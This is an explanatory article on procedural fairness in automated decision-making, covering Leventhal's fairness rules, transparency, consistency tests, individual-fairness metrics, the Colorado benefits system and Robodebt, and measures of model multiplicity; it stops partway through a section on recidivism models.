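# Procedural fairness in automated decision-making: making AI systems consistent and transparent

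## What procedural fairness asks of a decision-maker

Procedural fairness is the fairness of how someone makes a decision, rather than of the result. Courts have long cared about it, and psychologists have studied it in courtrooms, workplaces and public offices since the 1970s. It now matters for software too, because employers, lenders and public bodies use computers to screen job applications, score borrowers and recommend who should receive a benefit. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites surveys of human resources professionals in which the share of US organisations using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

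The decision subject is the person a decision is about. The deployer is the organisation that uses a system to make or support decisions, and the developer is whoever built the system, often a different firm. Some of these systems are predictive models, which a developer fits to past cases so that they output a score or class for a new one. Others are language models, which read and write text and which a deployer can instruct in words to judge a case. Two requirements of fair procedure are especially important for both kinds of system: like cases should go through the same procedure, and the people affected should be able to find out what that procedure is.

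### Process and result

Distributive fairness concerns who ends up with what. *Designing fair AI for managing employees in organizations* (Robert, Pierce and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes it from procedural fairness using the example of a woman who earns less than colleagues doing comparable work. Her low pay is a distributive issue, while whether her employer gives her a proper way to challenge it is a procedural one. The company could handle her appeal properly and still underpay her, or it could arrive at the right salary because a manager chose it on a whim.

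Technical work on fair AI has mostly concerned how outcomes are distributed. Of the 25 design papers that Robert and colleagues reviewed, 18 dealt with the fairness of outcomes. The best-known formal measures also focus on outcomes. Demographic parity, for instance, compares the rates at which different groups receive a favourable decision. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) argues that such measures are poor at capturing respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest. Its framework is at an early theoretical stage and has no data of its own yet, but the argument hardly depends on data, since approval rates don't show whether anyone could appeal.

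### Control over the process

The modern study of procedure began with the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, who in 1975 published research on how litigants react to court proceedings. *The Impact of Procedural Justice in Teams* (Colquitt, 1999) explains that a trial has two phases. The parties present evidence and arguments under a judge's authority, and then someone decides. Litigants can find one phase fair and the other unfair, so Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control, the chance to put one's case before the decision, from decision control, a say in the decision itself, which litigants rarely have. They found that people judge a procedure fairer when it gives them process control.

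They explained this by self-interest, since a litigant who cannot choose the verdict can at least influence it. Later findings fit that account only in part, because process control improves people's reactions even to verdicts that go against them. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed citizens who had dealt with the police or the courts, and found that their view of the procedure helped to explain how fair they found the experience, even after accounting for whether they had got what they wanted. Tyler and his colleague Allan Lind proposed that people also value a hearing because they learn something about their standing from it. In a study of AI hiring, Wang and colleagues found that job seekers valued a right of appeal no more when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it rejected 10%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people value appeals only as a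 way to correct mistakes.

Fair procedure matters most when the decision is unfavorable. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed 45 independent samples and found this pattern in most settings, from layoffs to arbitration hearings. In one experiment they describe, people did clerical work for fair or unfair pay, and the experimenter varied how validly he measured their performance and how considerately he treated them. People stole the most money when both the pay and the procedure were unfair. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average effect because the studies measured such different reactions, so their review is much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It still implies fairly directly that deployers should worry most about poor procedure when a system refuses people, since those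 who get what they asked for will overlook many of its faults.

All of this research concerns perceptions, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld stress. *Procedure*, by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues including Thibaut and Walker, went further and held that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only after considering how participants perceive them. That makes perception a necessary test, but not a sufficient one. Someone who receives a courteous letter may feel well treated by a system that would have reached the opposite answer on a second run, and she could not tell this from the letter.

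### Leventhal's six rules

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal extended the study of procedural fairness from courtrooms to the allocation of rewards and resources in general. *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (Leventhal, 1980) is the usual reference for six rules by which people judge whether a procedure is fair. According to Colquitt, the rules came from studies in which Leventhal asked participants to design fair procedures.

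Consistency means applying the procedure in the same way across persons and across time. An employee can notice for herself that her manager has changed his approach since last year, but to detect unequal treatment between people she has to know how he treated somebody else. Colquitt remarks that researchers have often measured consistency over time and neglected consistency between persons. To address this gap, he ran an experiment with teams of four whose leader, following a script, gave some members more say than others. Of the 22 statistically significant effects, 17 involved how the leader treated a member's teammates. That is roughly what one would expect if every comparison mattered equally, since three of the four comparisons he tested were of that kind. The experiment still shows that people who can see how others are treated take it into account.

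Bias suppression means that the decision-maker has no vested interest and considers every point of view, whatever their prior beliefs. Accuracy means that the procedure uses correct information.

Correctability means that people can appeal bad decisions. Robert and colleagues compare a dismissed worker who can take her case to a third party with one who can appeal only to the supervisor who dismissed her. Both can appeal, but the supervisor has already made up his mind, so a weak appeals process can also violate bias suppression.

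Representativeness means that the procedure reflects the concerns of all the groups the decision affects and gives them a voice. This rule includes Thibaut and Walker's process control. Finally, ethicality means that the procedure conforms to prevailing moral standards, which rule out bribery, deception and invasion of privacy. A lender that read applicants' private messages would break this rule even if its decisions became more accurate.

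Leventhal's rules can conflict with other things that matter. Patient, in *Pitfalls of administering justice in an inconsistent world*, points out that decision-makers sometimes have to adapt a rule to new information, and that consistency over time can conflict with moral conviction. If an office discovers in June that it has been misreading a rule since January, it should correct the mistake, even though its later decisions will then differ from its earlier ones. To be consistent, it must apply the correction to everyone in the same position, including people it refused in March.

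### Where transparency comes from

Leventhal's six rules do not include transparency. A committee could gather accurate facts, hear everyone concerned, apply the same criteria to each case and correct its errors on appeal, without publishing the criteria or giving reasons for its decisions. This would not break any of the rules, though people would find it odd and perhaps sinister.

The idea that a fair decision-maker is transparent entered the field through work on interactional justice, although writers on AI tend to attribute it to Leventhal. Robert and colleagues cite him when they define fair procedure as visible and consistent, and Lindermayr and colleagues cite him for a definition that begins with transparency. In *Organizational Justice*, Colquitt traces the idea to 1986, when Robert Bies and Joseph Moag, who were studying recruitment, observed that besides a decision and a procedure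 there is an encounter in which somebody carries the procedure out. They called the fairness of that encounter interactional justice, and it depended on respect, propriety, truthfulness and whether the authority justified the decision. Jerald Greenberg later grouped respect and propriety as interpersonal justice, and truthfulness and justification as informational justice, which is roughly the adequacy of the explanations that people receive.

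In 2001 Colquitt tested whether people's answers reflect these distinctions. He wrote separate questionnaire items for distributive, procedural, interpersonal and informational justice and gave them to two independent samples. A statistical model with four dimensions fitted the answers better than models with one, two or three. In later studies that used his questionnaire, ratings of procedural and informational justice correlated at 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 would mean they always moved together. So people who think well of a procedure usually think well of the explanation too, but the two ratings are not interchangeable.

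Other studies draw the line elsewhere. Colquitt's own dissertation, two years earlier, listed adequate explanation among the ways managers foster procedural justice. *Organizational justice, psychological distress, and stress-related behaviors by occupational class*, a study of Japanese employees, used a questionnaire whose procedural scale includes the chance to request clarification. In one tradition in legal studies, transparency is one of six marks of fair procedure. *Procedural justice in public health care resource allocation* reports that about 80 members of the British public, given this list, ranked transparency behind accuracy, consistency, impartiality and reversibility. The survey was small and covered only one kind of decision, so little can be concluded from the ranking.

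Colquitt's division is still useful in practice because the different failures need different repairs. A clearer decision letter won't fix a tool that gives erratic answers, and people can be left uninformed even when a tool is perfectly consistent. For automated systems, it also helps to divide transparency into system-level disclosure, which is published information about how a system works in general, and individual explanation, which is the set of reasons one person receives for one decision. Informational justice is mainly about what authorities tell the people they decide about, so it fits individual explanation more closely than system-level disclosure.

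### From rules for managers to requirements for systems

Each rule corresponds to something a deployer can build and an auditor can look for. The last row of the table comes from the work on informational justice, not from Leventhal's rules.

| Rule | What a manager does | What a deployer needs from an AI system | Evidence that the system meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Applies the same criteria to everyone, this year and last | The same case gets the same output on every run, and irrelevant details do not change it | Repeat runs on stored cases; pairs of cases that differ only in an irrelevant detail; a dated record of versions |
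| Bias suppression | Steps aside when personally interested; considers every side | Training data, inputs and goals that do not build in prejudice or the deployer's own financial interest | Error rates for each group; a written justification for each input; an audit by someone with no stake |
| Accuracy | Checks the facts before deciding | Correct and current data; outputs that hold up on new cases | Comparison of sampled records with source documents; error rates on cases that played no part in building the system |
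| Correctability | Offers an appeal to somebody else | A way to correct wrong data and obtain a fresh decision from a person with power to reverse the first | Number, duration and success rate of appeals; proof that corrections reach the stored record |
| Representativeness | Consults the groups concerned and lets people speak | A say for affected groups in setting the criteria; room for facts that the form does not cover | Records of consultation and of what it changed; cases in which an applicant's statement altered the decision |
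| Ethicality | Does not deceive, pry or take favours | Lawful and proportionate use of data; no concealment of the system's role | An inventory of data with a purpose for each item; a privacy review |
| Adequate explanation (informational justice) | Gives true reasons, candidly and in good time | A public account of how the system works; reasons that match what produced each decision | Tests of the reasons against the system's behaviour; decision subjects' own ratings of what they received |

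The evidence in the right-hand column varies a lot in strength. An engineer with a few hundred stored cases can measure whether a tool gives the same answer twice. But no measurement settles whether the right groups had a say in the criteria, and an organization can easily have minutes from consultations that had no effect on the criteria.

### Why consistency and transparency need each other

A person subject to a decision normally sees only her own case. If a lender tightened its criteria between Monday and Thursday, an applicant refused on Thursday cannot learn this from her refusal. Checking consistency from outside requires knowing what the procedure was and how it treated other people. A deployer can limit that information to an auditor bound by confidentiality, and privacy or the risk of fraud is sometimes a good reason to do so. But this still means disclosing it to one outsider,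 whom everyone else then has to trust.

Transparency also depends on consistency. Suppose a language model recommends approval for a file on one run and refusal on the next. Even if the deployer publishes the model's full instructions, the applicant will not know why she got the answer she did, because the instructions were the same both times. Likewise, if twelve caseworkers each follow their own habits, the official policy describes a procedure that none of them uses. A declared lottery avoids this problem because everyone enters on the same terms and the organisers can state those terms exactly, including the role of chance.

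A deployer can run a system that is consistent and transparent but still bad. For example, it could publish a rule that refuses every applicant who has moved house twice in five years, and a computer would apply it without exception. Anyone who objects to this has to appeal to Leventhal's other rules or to distributive fairness.

### Where the comparison with a manager strains

Leventhal wrote about human decision-makers, and two of his rules assume features that a machine lacks. Bias suppression assumes someone with interests and prior beliefs to hold in check. A scoring model has no intentions and gains nothing from a refusal, but its outputs can still be skewed by the records the developer chose to fit it to or the goal the deployer set. An inquiry into motive therefore has to focus on the developer and deployer. The inquiry also has to look beyond motive, because skew may enter without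 anyone intending it.

Automated systems also make it difficult to give people a hearing. Process control, as Thibaut and Walker meant it, involves putting one's case to somebody who might be persuaded. A predictive model accepts only the fields on its form, so an applicant whose best argument fits none of them cannot make it. A language model can take in a free-text statement, which is an improvement, but the deployer has to test whether the statement affects the output. Even if it does, people may not get what they value in a hearing if part of that value is recognition by another person. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment gave human involvement more weight than an appeal, an opt-out, an explanation or an independent audit. Human involvement affected their choices about as much as a cut in wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

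Software is in one respect easier to hold to the rules than a person is. Consistency between persons, which researchers found awkward to study in people, is among the easier rules to test in software. A manager can't forget a case and decide it afresh with the applicant's name changed, but a deployer can run that test on software thousands of times with little effort.

### A rent-support scheme

In an invented example, a city runs a rent-support scheme that receives 10,000 applications a year from tenants. A software tool reads each application and recommends approval or refusal to a caseworker, who makes the decision. The city is the deployer, the firm that sold it the tool is the developer, and the tenants are the decision subjects. A fault in one application in a hundred affects 100 households a year, and each household sees only its own decision letter.

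Two neighbouring tenants with the same rent and income apply in the same week. The tool recommends approval for one and refusal for the other, and the caseworkers follow it. The tenants compare letters and complain. The city has to do more than point out that the same tool handled both applications. It has to establish what procedure the tool was supposed to follow, in which of several senses that procedure was the same for both tenants, and whether their cases were alike in the ways relevant to the decision.

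## Deciding what the procedure is and which cases count as alike

The city cannot answer its two tenants until it has a written procedure to compare their cases against. To be usable, the procedure must state which facts count and where each comes from, how the facts combine into a recommendation, what the caseworker adds, any exceptions, and the date it takes effect. A sentence such as "the tool assesses eligibility" is too vague.

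Leventhal's consistency rule calls for the "same procedure", which can mean four things for software. A tool can satisfy one of these meanings and fail another.

| Sense | What it requires | How the rent-support tool could fail | What the same tool could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same input gives the same output on every run | The software involves an element of chance, so a caseworker who reruns an approved file gets a refusal | One rule for all persons: every tenant faces the same instructions and the same element of chance |
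| Invariance | Changes to a case that should not matter do not change its output | A scanned payslip lowers the score, while a typed one with the same figures does not | Repeatability: the scanned version gets the same low score every time |
| One rule for all persons | The same criteria apply to everybody | Staff in the northern office enter income before tax, and staff in the southern office enter it after tax | Stability over time: both offices have worked this way for years |
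| Stability over time | The criteria stay the same until the deployer announces a change | The developer installs a new version in June without telling anyone, and approvals fall | Repeatability: each version, taken alone, always gives the same answer |

Suppose one tenant applied in the north and the other in the south. If the city reruns both files, then swaps the names, and gets the same two answers each time, it has shown only that the tool is consistent given the numbers staff typed in.

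The requirement of one rule for all persons is harder to define than it appears in the table. Any two rules can be combined into one by adding a condition, such as "count income before tax if the tenant applied in the north, and after tax otherwise". The same rule then applies to every tenant, but tenants in the north are no better off than they were under two rules. The requirement therefore rules out little until the city has decided which differences between tenants may matter. Invariance also depends on such a decision, because it needs a list of changes that should not matter.

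### Measuring how alike two people are

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the principle of treating like cases alike into an inequality:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the system gives x each possible outcome. D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different the two people are for the purpose of this decision. Both run from 0 to 1. Roughly, a system may treat two people differently only to the extent that they differ.

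When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, D is the gap between the two tenants' chances of approval. If x has a 90% chance and y has a 70% chance, then D = ½(|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2. The system passes for this pair if d(x, y) is at least 0.2. If the city considers the tenants nearly identical and sets d(x, y) = 0.05, the system fails.

The condition also covers the many tools that involve no chance. A tool that always gives the same file the same answer gives each tenant a probability of either 0 or 1, so D for any pair is also either 0 or 1. Suppose the city supports tenants who spend more than 40% of their income on rent, and its d grows by 0.05 with each percentage point of difference. For tenants at 39.5% and 40.5%, d is 0.05 but D is 1. Under a gradual d, every sharp cut-off breaks the condition in this way.

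The city could comply by letting the chance of approval rise steadily from 0 at 30% to 1 at 50%. Everyone in between would then face a lottery, and decisions would no longer be repeatable unless the city drew once for each tenant and stored the result. Alternatively, the city could keep its cut-off, like the many in tax and benefit law, and argue that crossing 40% is itself a large difference, perhaps because the council chose that line after a public debate.

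The inequality also sets only an upper limit on D. A city that refused all 10,000 applications would satisfy it, because D would be 0 for every pair. Dwork and colleagues therefore add a loss function, which scores how badly each decision serves the deployer's purpose. They show that, for a given d, an algorithm can use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the system M with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy the inequality.

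No algorithm can choose the distance d in the same way. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They concede that justifying d is one of the hardest parts of their framework, and their mathematics works equally well with a bad d. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) lists as a drawback of the method that the people who set the policy have to define the distance, which is not simple.

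Suppose two tenants have equal rent and income, but one has savings worth a year's rent. If the scheme exists to prevent evictions, the savings matter a lot, since that tenant can pay her landlord for months. If it exists to make up for low wages, the savings arguably shouldn't count, and counting them would penalise thrift. The city can learn from past records how often people with savings fall behind on rent, but it can't use them to decide what the scheme is for. Dwork and colleagues note that machine learning can help build a similarity metric. But if a developer fits the metric to the city's old decisions, it will reproduce earlier caseworkers' judgments about which cases are alike.

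Some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, which in effect adjusts d. People who argue about this practice usually disagree about what the score should measure, and rarely about the arithmetic.

Instead of writing d as a formula, the city could show a panel of tenants and caseworkers 200 pairs of anonymised files, ask which pairs deserve the same answer, and compare the tool's recommendations with the replies. Dwork and colleagues discuss asking experts about pairs in this way. They also point out that an auditor can use a metric to check an existing system, even if the metric depends on facts the system never receives.

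### Which facts may count

Deciding which facts the tool may use at all is an easier part of the choice. For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people in the United States about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Respondents rated how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information from its questionnaire in bail decisions. Of the 196 respondents recruited on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, 95% accepted the use of current charges and 94% the defendant's own criminal record. Acceptance fell to 68% for substance abuse, 46% for personality, 26% for the criminal records of family and friends, and 21% for education and behaviour at school. The other 380 respondents, a more representative sample, ranked the items similarly but agreed with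 one another less.

Majorities rejected five of the ten items even though none was race or sex, so people's objections were much broader than discrimination. In a pilot survey, respondents cited relevance in 74% of their answers, and in more than 40% they cited whether the fact can be measured reliably or whether it causes the outcome. The full list has eight such properties, including privacy and whether the person chose the thing in question. A simple statistical model could use someone's ratings of the eight properties to predict whether she would call an item fair, and it was right about 88% of the time.

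Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people share a way of reasoning and disagree mainly about facts, such as whether a dangerous neighbourhood makes a defendant more likely to break bail. If so, evidence could sometimes settle their disagreements. But this may be too optimistic. Someone who thinks a question is unfair may call it irrelevant for that reason, and the model would then be predicting her fairness judgment from a rating that it had influenced. The researchers found that asking about fairness barely changed the other ratings, but people could already have had an opinion about fairness that affected those ratings.

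Excluding facts that many people think it unfair to use can make a model less accurate. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues scored sets of inputs by the share of people who consider every input in the set fair. Adding an input can never raise this score. If 90% of tenants accept the use of income and 80% accept rent arrears, between 70% and 80% accept both. They then fitted a model to each of the 512 possible combinations of nine facts about defendants in Florida. A model restricted to widely accepted facts got most of its accuracy from the number of prior offences. Adding age, which many respondents thought unfair, made it considerably more accurate.

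Respondents were also more willing to accept the use of a fact if it made predictions more accurate, and much less willing if it produced more false alarms for one group than for another. So a city that surveys its tenants should tell them how using each fact affects accuracy and the false alarms for each group.

These percentages concern American criminal justice, so the city can't use them as its own, but the general pattern seems to hold elsewhere. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed six studies of inputs and reports that people consider facts directly related to the decision the fairest to use. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) cites a study in which judgments were mostly consistent across six kinds of decision.

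*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that this approach has a more basic problem, because it covers only the inputs and not the logic that connects them to the decision. This seems right, since even if every tenant accepted the use of income, the tool could still give lower scores to tenants whose income had recently fallen.

### Rules and standards

The city also has to decide how precisely to specify what result follows from the facts. It can use a rule, which fixes the result in advance, such as "approve if rent exceeds 40% of income", or a standard, which names a consideration and leaves the decision-maker to weigh it, such as "approve if the household would otherwise suffer serious hardship".

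Citron's 2008 law article *Technological Due Process* sets out the case for rules and the case for standards. Rules let people know in advance where they stand, stop officials from favouring applicants they like, and spare officials from reopening the same question in every case. Standards let an official fit the decision to the facts and handle situations that the policy's writers did not foresee. They also make the official state a choice that a rule would hide.

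Citron worried that automation would lead agencies to favour rules over standards merely because rules are cheaper to code. She cites an account from Massachusetts, where technology specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been hard to automate. In her view, agencies should automate only where consistency matters more than discretion, and should not automate any policy that lets people plead extenuating circumstances. When she wrote, software could only apply rules. A deployer can now automate a standard by instructing a language model to look for "serious hardship", but still has to find out how the model applies those words and whether it applies them consistently.

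Standards applied by people may be less flexible than they sound. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail cases that 21 magistrates decided in Harris County, Texas. The county has a rule that people facing most minor charges are released promptly and automatically. For the more serious minor charges, it has a standard under which a magistrate holds a hearing and may demand money bail only on "clear and convincing evidence" of danger or flight.

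The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with small decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases. In about 18% of the cases, no good tree reproduced the magistrate's decision. After the researchers set these cases aside, a tree with at most five levels matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Removing cases that the trees got wrong inflates these match rates. The researchers read the records of 100 of the removed cases, and every one involved an error on a form, charges in another county, or details that the database lacked, such as how violent an assault had been.

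They also compared similar cases and found that a magistrate reached the same result in two of them 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. To decide which cases were similar, the researchers had to choose their own d, which gave extra weight to the type of offence and the defendant's age. It couldn't include how violent an assault was, so some of the disagreement may have been justified. It is unlikely that all of it was, because the same gap in the data affects comparisons between one magistrate's own cases. The county's magistrates shared one written standard but applied something closer to 21 unpublished rules.

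### How programmers change policy by accident

If the city opts for a rule, the rule may change when someone puts it into code. In 2004 Colorado launched a computer system to decide who could receive food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. According to Citron, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that were in neither federal nor state law. Others refused Medicaid to pregnant women and stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems. The system also wrongly gave food stamps to college students who did not work the 20 hours a week that federal law required. It made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions in total.

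No legislator or senior official had chosen these policies. A programmer has to turn each provision of a regulation into a definite instruction, and whatever she chooses then applies to everyone. Citron argues that programmers are in effect making policy, without the public consultation that US agencies normally have to hold when they make rules. Leaving something out can have the same effect. In 2005, Florida's online application had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, so these relatives could not apply at all, which violated state law.

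Colorado's caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. The cancer rule took two years to fix, even though newspapers had reported on it. NCLEJ, a legal advocacy group, was among those who sued in August 2004 over delays and lost benefits, and a court approved a settlement in January 2008. The state repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food stamps (Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality, 2026).

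A set of worked cases is an inexpensive way to catch errors. Before the developer writes any code, the city's policy staff could invent 300 tenants and work out by hand what the rules entitle each of them to. Once the tool is built, they could run it on all 300 and compare the results. In Colorado, including one pregnant applicant and one cancer patient in such a list would have exposed two of the errors before launch. Worked cases matter even more for systems that nobody programs rule by rule, because officials have no coded rules to compare with the law. Ho, a law professor at Stanford, mentions a state agency that claimed its AI system had taught itself all of the state's eligibility rules.

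### Robodebt

Software can also carry out an unlawful rule exactly as its designers intended. Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

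The problem was income averaging. A person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but the scheme spread her annual income evenly across the year. For example, a seasonal worker might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claim benefits in the other 13, when she earns nothing. Averaging her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she truthfully reported no income.

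Suppose, using invented figures, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200. She earned nothing in the fortnights when she claimed, so she was correctly paid A$500. Her averaged income of A$1,000 would have reduced her entitlement to 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200), or A$100. The scheme would therefore calculate an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and bill her for A$5,200, although she owed nothing.

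Robodebt would have done well on most tests of consistency. It applied one formula to everyone and always gave the same answer for the same figures. The formula was correct for people with steady earnings, because their average income was their actual income. Its fault was that averaging counted any two people with A$26,000 a year as alike, although the law could treat a seasonal worker and a steady earner with that income very differently.

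A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, delivered its final report on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. According to a summary by APRA (2024), an Australian financial regulator, the commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income calculation provisions of the Social Security Act. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted this passage in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the report was released. The government had already cancelled the debts in 2020.

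Compensation has taken much longer. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion as of June 2026. About 125,000 people are to receive payments free of tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed the related bill in September, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) shows. The dispute is not quite over, because the company that financed the class action went to the appeals court over the payout in August, as Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

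### The objection from individual circumstances

Cases like Robodebt support the old objection that justice requires attention to each person's circumstances, which no procedure fixed in advance can provide. A tenant who misses a deadline because she was in hospital gets the same refusal as one who forgot. Manchanda and colleagues, who take no side, add that people may prefer individual judgment because they find it more legitimate, whether or not it is more accurate.

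Some of this is an objection to bad rules. Robodebt ignored differences that the law already recognised, and a better rule would have respected them. Caseworkers who consider individual circumstances also still need to be consistent. If a caseworker excuses a tenant who was in hospital, the next tenant in hospital can fairly ask for the same treatment, and the exception starts to become a rule.

Some cases still involve circumstances that nobody foresaw. In the Texas records, some bail decisions depended on details that no field in the database could hold. The computer scientist Reuben Binns accepts that individual justice needs human judgment, but replies that the work can be divided between people and rules.

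In the rent-support scheme, caseworkers could apply the rule to ordinary files and a hardship standard to files with a listed trigger, such as a statement that mentions illness or violence, records that contradict each other, or a request from the tenant. If 6% of applications met a trigger, caseworkers would have about a dozen a week to consider individually. Citron suggests that the software list the factors to consider and require the official to enter her reasons and the weight she gave each factor. Every few months, the city could review these reasons and turn the recurring ones into rules. It would also need to limit overrides so that discretion doesn't spread to every file.

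The triggers are the weak point, because a tenant who doesn't know that her hospital stay matters won't mention it. Discretion then mostly helps people who know how to ask for it. The city can partly correct this by asking every applicant whether anything prevented her from applying on time.

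## Choosing among predictive models that are equally accurate

The city could have its developer fit a predictive model to past cases instead of writing every rule itself. Suppose the scheme is meant to prevent evictions, and the developer has records of 20,000 tenants from before it began, including whether each fell into serious arrears. The software searches for the weighting of income, rent and savings that best predicts arrears, and the tool recommends approving tenants whose predicted risk is high enough.

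There is usually no single best way to weight the factors in a prediction. Many models are about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. The model a developer happens to keep may therefore reject a rental applicant whom another, equally accurate model would have approved.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The selection of tenants in the records is partly luck, and a few hundred different tenants would have produced slightly different weights. Many training methods also start from random values, set by a number called the seed, so two runs on identical records can produce different models. A small change in the weights can turn approval into refusal for a tenant close to the cut-off, but it rarely matters for a tenant far from it.

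Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no traits, A and B. Twenty-five people have neither trait, 25 have only A, 25 have only B and 25 have both. The correct answer is yes for people with exactly one trait. A linear model, which adds up points for each trait and compares the total with a cut-off, can get at most 75 people right. There are four ways to do that, each wrong about a different group of 25. The four models are therefore equally accurate, and each person gets a wrong answer from exactly one of them.

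### Ambiguity and discrepancy

To measure multiplicity, Marx and colleagues start from the model that a developer would normally keep, the baseline h₀. They then consider every model h of the same type whose error rate is at most ε higher. They allow this small tolerance because a model that does slightly worse on old records may do better on new cases. Over these competing models they define two quantities for n people:

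ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two models disagree about person i, and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different answer from at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose answers would change if the developer switched to one particular competitor. In the example with 100 people, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%. Discrepancy also sets an upper limit on churn, the share of decisions that change when a developer switches between such models.

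Marx and colleagues computed ambiguity and discrepancy for eight datasets on reoffending. For the 5,380 defendants in the data from the COMPAS debate, with a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. Ambiguity can also differ by race. In the data on violent reoffending, it was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

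Accuracy limits discrepancy. Two models can disagree about a yes-or-no answer only if one of them is wrong, so discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. The COMPAS baseline was wrong 32.7% of the time, so discrepancy could have been as high as 66%.

Ambiguity is easy to underestimate. To compute it exactly, the researchers found the most accurate model that gave each person the opposite answer, and checked whether its accuracy was within the tolerance. When they instead trained 1,100 ordinary models with different settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. So a developer who trains a few dozen models may find multiplicity, but can't rule it out.

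### The agreement rate

Ambiguity treats a tenant whom one model in a thousand would refuse the same as a tenant who splits the models down the middle. The agreement rate distinguishes them. It is the chance that two models drawn at random give the same decision on a case, and Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, call it self-consistency. They resample the training records many times and train one model on each sample. If B₀ of the B models refuse a tenant and B₁ approve her, then

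agreement rate = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

There are B(B − 1)/2 pairs of models, and B₀·B₁ of those pairs disagree. Ten models make 45 pairs:

| Split among ten models | Pairs that disagree | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 9–1 | 9 | 0.80 |
| 8–2 | 16 | 0.64 |
| 7–3 | 21 | 0.53 |
| 5–5 | 25 | 0.44 |

When ten models split 8–2 on a case, two of them drawn at random would disagree more than a third of the time. With a cut-off of 0.80 for the probability that two models agree, a deployer would let the tool decide automatically only the cases that split 9–1 or 10–0. In the rent-support scheme, where caseworkers make the decisions, the tool would give a recommendation in those cases and none in the others. Cooper and colleagues mostly use 101 models and a cut-off of 0.75, so at least 87 models have to agree. They think the right cut-off depends on the task.

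For about half of the people in the COMPAS data, the agreement rate was below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so choosing a model was like tossing a coin to decide their prediction. In a standard dataset about adults' incomes, most people had a rate above 0.9. The agreement rate does not measure accuracy. If the old records are misleading about a certain kind of tenant, all ten models may make the same wrong prediction about her, which would give her an agreement rate of 1.

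### Evidence from prisons and hospitals

Suppose ten models are each wrong about 30% of people. If those errors are spread as evenly as possible, three models are wrong about each person, and the average agreement rate between pairs of models is 0.53. If all ten are wrong about the same people, they agree perfectly. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) proves that the even spread is the worst case for agreement in any finite set of models, then checks how close real models come to it.

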